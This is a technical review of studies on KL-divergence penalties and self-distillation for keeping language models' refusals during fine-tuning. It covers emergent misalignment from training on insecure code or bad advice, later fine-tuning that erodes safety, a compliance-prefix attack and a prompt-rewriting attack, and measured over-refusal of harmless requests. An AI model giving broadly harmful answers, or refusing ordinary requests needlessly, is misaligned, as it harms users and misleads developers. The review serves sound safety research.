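The α-divergence runs are the cleanest evidence here, and they favour the forward-KL end of the family, but they cover only one model, one training task and one penalty weight. A better test for refusals would compute both directions from full next-token distributions, on the same harmful and ordinary prompts and the same partial responses. It would adjust β separately for each direction until the two students had gained equally on the new task, then compare their refusals.

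### Training on the student's own text can still forget

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that on-policy training does not prevent forgetting under every loss, though Chen and colleagues' results might suggest that it does. They studied self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given feedback on the task. The student writes a response without the feedback, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. GRPO is also on-policy, but it gives each response a single score.

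The researchers trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on mathematics and 65.7% on science when it trained on those subjects, while GRPO reached 44.7% and 56.4%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to where it began, and its tool use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category.

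Results were worse when the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step: the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero. SDPO trains the student on every token of every response, so a small error in the teacher affects the student many times, and updating the teacher towards the student then carries the error back. When training on mathematics alone, Wang and colleagues got better results by copying the student into the teacher every ten steps and freezing the teacher in between. The average over five tests rose to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% for a teacher frozen throughout and 65.3% for one updated at every step.

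The frozen teacher in these runs had feedback about the new task, so moving towards it meant learning that task. Nothing trained the student to respond to old prompts as it used to, so the teacher was not an anchor in the sense used for alignment. Thinking Machines instead used the original model without hints as the teacher, on ordinary chat prompts, and this restored most of the lost instruction-following. The same per-token loss can therefore weaken or restore an old behaviour, depending on what information the teacher has and which prompts are used to train the student.

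After SDPO training on a single subject, scores usually rose on tests very similar to the training data and on very different ones, and fell most on tests in between. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the original model scored 62.9%. SDPO with a frozen teacher lowered this to between 58.7% and 61.6%, depending on the subject, while GRPO never took it below 62.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such questions are close enough to the training data for the updates to affect them, but too different to benefit. If refusals behave similarly, fine-tuning a model on ordinary chemistry would most endanger its refusals of requests about chemical weapons. That is a guess from test scores, but it is a good reason for the penalty's prompts to include harmful requests that resemble the new task.

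## How well do these penalties protect refusals in direct tests?

Most experiments with KL penalties measure whether a model keeps its skills. The few that measure safety variously count harmful answers to innocent questions, harmful answers to dangerous requests, or refusals of harmless requests. A model can improve on one measure and get worse on another, so a good safety score doesn't always mean that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

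### A penalty on the fine-tuning data itself

Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code, or of bad legal, medical or security advice. The training questions were innocent, and the harm in the answers was subtle. They then asked the model eight general questions, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini score the replies out of 100. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

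The token-level penalty had a weight of 0.1 and was computed off-policy, on prompts and partial responses from the fine-tuning data. The paper doesn't specify the direction of the KL. An earlier poster by Kaczer (2025) lists a GKD-style penalty, but GKD allows either direction.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies to the general questions and to new questions from the field the model was trained on. The second number measures how well the model learned its harmful task.

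| Training data | Fine-tuning alone, general / task | KL penalty, general / task | 5% selected safe data, general / task | 5% original model's answers, general / task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 54.1 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 2.5 / 23.4 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 4.5 / 54.0 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 | 1.6 / 17.3 |

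The penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment in every field, although it never covered the general questions. Limiting how far the outputs moved on legal prompts also limited the weight changes that would have worsened other answers. Some of this protection came from learning less, since harmful answers within the field also fell, though not in proportion. With medical data, misaligned replies fell by 92% on general questions and by 31% on medical ones.

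The pattern held for the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, where general misalignment fell from 40.8% to 5.8% with legal data and from 35.4% to 2.5% with medical data. Each figure comes from a single run, and a second run of the 7-billion-parameter model on legal data with the same settings gave 3.0% instead of 2.2%.

How much learning the penalty costs depends on the data, as the results at other weights show:

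| Penalty weight | Code, general / task | Medical, general / task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 19.8 / 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 15.4 / 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 10.3 / 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 6.6 |

With insecure code, a penalty weight of 0.03 removed most of the misalignment with almost no loss in task performance. With medical advice, the same weight left half of the misalignment, and a weight of 0.1 reduced task performance by nearly a third.

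### When the new task contradicts the reference

On one harmless task, the penalty prevented learning altogether. Kaczér and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems in which + means multiply and × means add. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 0% to 30%, but with the penalty it stayed at 0%. In two harder versions, which redefine all four operators, the penalised model scored 1% and 0%, compared with 34% and 38% without the penalty. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the penalised model did better, scoring 48% against 37%.

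A weight of 0.1 shouldn't cause such a complete failure by itself. Suppose that the data always give the new answer and the reference gives it once in a million times. Under forward KL, the best next-token distribution is

best = (data + β · reference) / (1 + β),

so at β = 0.1 the student would give the new answer 91% of the time. Under reverse KL the figure is about 69%. Perhaps training was too short to get there. Or perhaps the software adds up the KL over tokens but averages the task loss, in which case the effective weight for a 100-token answer would be 10, and forward KL would leave the new answer only 9%. A developer who copies the value 0.1 into another program should check how that program scales the two terms.

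The penalty did no such damage on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the penalty. Five repeats of ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the gain is probably real. The answers are extracts from the passage, so the reference model may already have given the right words a reasonable probability, which could explain why the penalty did no harm.

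Kaczér and colleagues also ran GRPO on school mathematics with a smaller Qwen model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% with β = 0.1, and to 78% with β = 0.3. With β = 1, it fell to 61%. They didn't measure misalignment in those runs, so we don't know whether the penalty reduced it.

### Safe examples as an alternative

The last two columns of the first table show a different defence, which mixes harmless instructions and good answers into the fine-tuning data. For the selected version, Kaczér and colleagues chose examples whose probability differed most between an aligned and a misaligned model. An extra 5% of these examples protected the 7-billion-parameter model at least as well as the KL penalty did, and the model still learned its task. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected safe data was the best defence they tried.

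At 32 billion parameters, the comparison is less clear. With 5% of selected data, general misalignment was 4.0% after legal training, 7.9% after medical training and 5.7% after security training. With the KL penalty, it was lower for medical (2.5%) and security (2.9%) but higher for legal (5.8%). All the fields fell below 0.5% only with 50% of extra data.

The version with the original model's own answers acts as a sampled forward KL, computed on general prompts instead of the task's prompts. It protected the smaller model about as well as the explicit penalty on code, legal and security data, but less well on medical data. It didn't reduce learning in any field, which suggests that much of the learning lost under the explicit penalty was lost because the penalty was applied to the same prompts on which the model was supposed to change. With the explicit penalty, however, at most 2.3% of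 general replies were incoherent, compared with 9% to 17% with the sampled version.

These results don't show that refusals survived. The general questions weren't dangerous requests, and Kaczér and colleagues had filtered refusals out of the selected data. Fine-tuning on harmless, helpful answers like these weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A developer who used this method could end up with a model that gives decent advice but also explains how to make a nerve agent.

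*Selective Generalization* reaches a different conclusion about the two defences. In its experiments, simply adding alignment data to the training mix didn't prevent misalignment, while a KL penalty computed on alignment data did better than more sophisticated methods. Like the sampled version above, this penalty has the advantage of not directly resisting change on the task's own prompts.

### Would stopping earlier do as well?

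A penalised student may be safer partly because it has learned less, so the natural comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning that stops earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and saved checkpoints during training. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. In seven runs, the insecure version became significantly more misaligned than the secure one. In five of those seven, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the final skill and no significant misalignment.

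Early stopping failed on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on the same benchmark, and none had a checkpoint that avoided this while keeping 90% of the skill. Kaczér and colleagues' results at different penalty weights show the same contrast, since misalignment was easy to separate from the task on code but much harder on medical data. The penalty may still work better than early stopping on medical data, where a weight of 0.1 removed 92% of the general misalignment and kept 69% of the task behaviour. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measures.

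Developers who can't save checkpoints can lower the learning rate instead. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. A KL penalty should have to outperform this simple baseline.

### After the penalty is gone

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) used a KL penalty to confine harmful behaviour to the field of the training data. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the protection was fragile. The penalised model had a higher loss on its training data, and a little more training without the penalty made it broadly misaligned. The broadly misaligned solution still had a lower task loss, and the penalty had only kept the model from reaching it.

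This is a problem for any developer whose customers can fine-tune the model again. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) try to solve it in advance by training the model so that its refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, FRPO, trains a model π to maximise the lowest average reward that any later fine-tuned version Q could have while KL(Q ‖ π) stays under a limit. This is a reverse KL, because Q is the student and π is its reference, though they call it a forward KL.

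The worst Q within the limit has a familiar form:

Q(y) = π(y) · exp( −reward(y)/λ ) / Z.

This is the reverse KL optimum for a reward that favours harm, with λ in place of β. A tighter limit means a larger λ. Sabbaghi and colleagues fix λ in advance, which leaves π to maximise

−λ · ln( average of exp( −reward/λ ) over π's responses ),

minus the usual KL penalty to its own starting point.

Suppose a refusal earns 1, a compliant answer earns 0, and λ is 0.2. Raising the refusal rate from 99% to 99.99% increases the ordinary average reward by only 0.0099, but increases this objective by 0.178. The worst Q would refuse 40% of the time at the lower rate and 98.5% at the higher one. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides almost no incentive to remove the last 1% of compliance, even though how firmly the reference refuses largely determines what later training can undo.

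Sabbaghi and colleagues prepared Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They penalized divergence from the starting model by adding k3 to the loss on text the model wrote itself, so the penalty's average gradient was that of a token-level forward KL. They then fine-tuned the models with no penalty. After training on Alpaca or on school mathematics, the models prepared with FRPO still refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench than models prepared with GRPO on the same data. This wasn't because the FRPO models learned less, since the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% on the mathematics and the GRPO version 55.5%.

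They also plotted the safety reward against the KL per token from the prepared model, across 48 fine-tuning settings. FRPO had the higher safety reward over the whole range. This compares safety at similar drift, but between two starting models rather than two penalties. The theory doesn't guarantee the result, because its limit applies to the KL over whole responses. The experiments allow up to 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats over 200 tokens, which is far more than it takes to lose a refusal completely.

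The work addresses over-refusal mainly with the 1,000 harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones and for which the model is rewarded for answering helpfully. During the safety training, this reward was slightly higher for FRPO than for GRPO. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the prepared models with a reward for helpfulness, the settings that best preserved safety produced slightly less helpful models.

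FRPO also works alongside anchoring. Sabbaghi and colleagues had each prepared model answer 5% of the safety prompts, then added the answers to the mathematics data. This preserved more of the safety reward, and FRPO with the added answers did best. The answers act as a sampled forward KL to the prepared model on the prompts where refusals matter.

### Training towards a copy that is told to refuse

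*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* measures harmful answers, over-refusal and reasoning together. Its method, OPSA, uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher gets an added instruction to refuse when the prompt is harmful and to help when it is harmless. The student generates the responses without either instruction, and a token-level KL pulls it towards the teacher. The paper's formula is a forward KL, but the main runs use half forward and half reverse.

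The comparison method, ThinkSafe, starts from the same prompts. The original model writes refusals under a similar instruction, a classifier removes the unsafe ones, and the student trains on the saved text. The table gives the average percentage of replies that were harmful on three tests and the average percentage of harmless requests that were refused on two.

| Model | Harmful: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Harmless refused: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
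|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 0.7 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

OPSA usually made the models safer than ThinkSafe did, with fewer needless refusals. Its average reasoning score over the five models was 67.9%, close to the 68.3% before training, while ThinkSafe's was 64.8%. But both methods made every model refuse more harmless requests than before. On one test of ordinary harmless prompts, OPSA's worst case was Qwen3-1.7B, whose refusal rate rose from 0% to 21%. ThinkSafe's was R1-Distill-1.5B, whose rate rose from 0.5% to 27%.

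The paper attributes the advantage to on-policy training. That is plausible, but OPSA and ThinkSafe also use different divergences, and OPSA learns from the teacher's probabilities while ThinkSafe learns from the single token written at each position. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of token-level and sequence-level training, because the two have the same gradient when a frozen model writes the text.

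One attack tests the benefit of student-written prefixes more directly. It begins the model's response with words that suggest compliance and lets the model continue. Before safety training, R1-Distill-8B gave a harmful answer in 26.6% of attempts. ThinkSafe cut this to 8.2% and OPSA to 0.4%. OPSA did better than ThinkSafe against this attack on all five models. But it did worse on three of the five against an attack that keeps rewriting the prompt until one version succeeds, so training on student-written prefixes is not a general defence.

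The results depended heavily on the teacher's instruction. A mild instruction turned only 11% of Qwen3-0.6B's replies to harmful prompts from unsafe to safe, and after training towards that teacher, the student still gave harmful replies to 73% of HarmBench requests. A strict instruction turned 78% of replies safe, and the student then gave harmful replies to only 5% of requests. But the student also refused 23.5% of ordinary harmless prompts with the strict instruction, compared with 0.3% with the mild one, which contradicts the paper's claim that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly. These runs used 96 harmful prompts, and the main runs used far more data.

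### Forward against reverse, with refusals as the outcome

An appendix to the same paper reports runs that differ only in the divergence. Each run trained Qwen3-0.6B on the same data with forward KL, reverse KL or an equal mixture of the two, computed per token on text the model generated.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, HarmBench | 1.1% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
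| Harmful replies, average of three tests | 11.8% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, average of two tests | 10.3% | 8.5% | 6.4% |

Forward KL gave the fewest harmful replies and the most needless refusals. Compared with reverse KL, it lowered harmful replies by 1.7 points and raised needless refusals by 1.8 points. Forward KL may teach refusal better, or it may only have moved the student further towards refusing everything. Distinguishing these explanations would have required training both students to the same distance from the original model, or to the same rate of needless refusals.

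Each variant had only one training run, so the differences between them may be mostly noise. The mixture's gradient is the average of the forward and reverse KL gradients, so its results should fall roughly between the results for those two. On all five tests, they fell outside that range by about as much as forward and reverse KL differ from each other. A small effect of KL direction would also fit *LEAF-OPD*, where forward and reverse KL did equally well once the teacher's signal was strong.

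None of these studies compares forward and reverse KL at equal drift while counting refusals that the model already had. OPSA and *LEAF-OPD* vary the direction, but they teach refusals instead of preserving them. Kaczér and colleagues do preserve existing behaviour, but they use one penalty without stating its direction, and they count misaligned advice rather than refusals. Sabbaghi and colleagues count refusals across a range of drift, but their later fine-tuning has no penalty. The closest test of token-level against sequence-level training is Strauss and colleagues' distillation experiment, which didn't match drift either.

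The standard tests also reveal almost nothing about whether a student keeps refusals that make up a minority of the reference's answers. Over-refusal tests count every refusal of a harmless request as a mistake, so if a reference sensibly declines to give a drug dose five times in 100, a student that never declines scores better. The original models in OPSA's experiments had little of this behaviour to lose, since they refused at most 3.2% of the harmless requests in either test.
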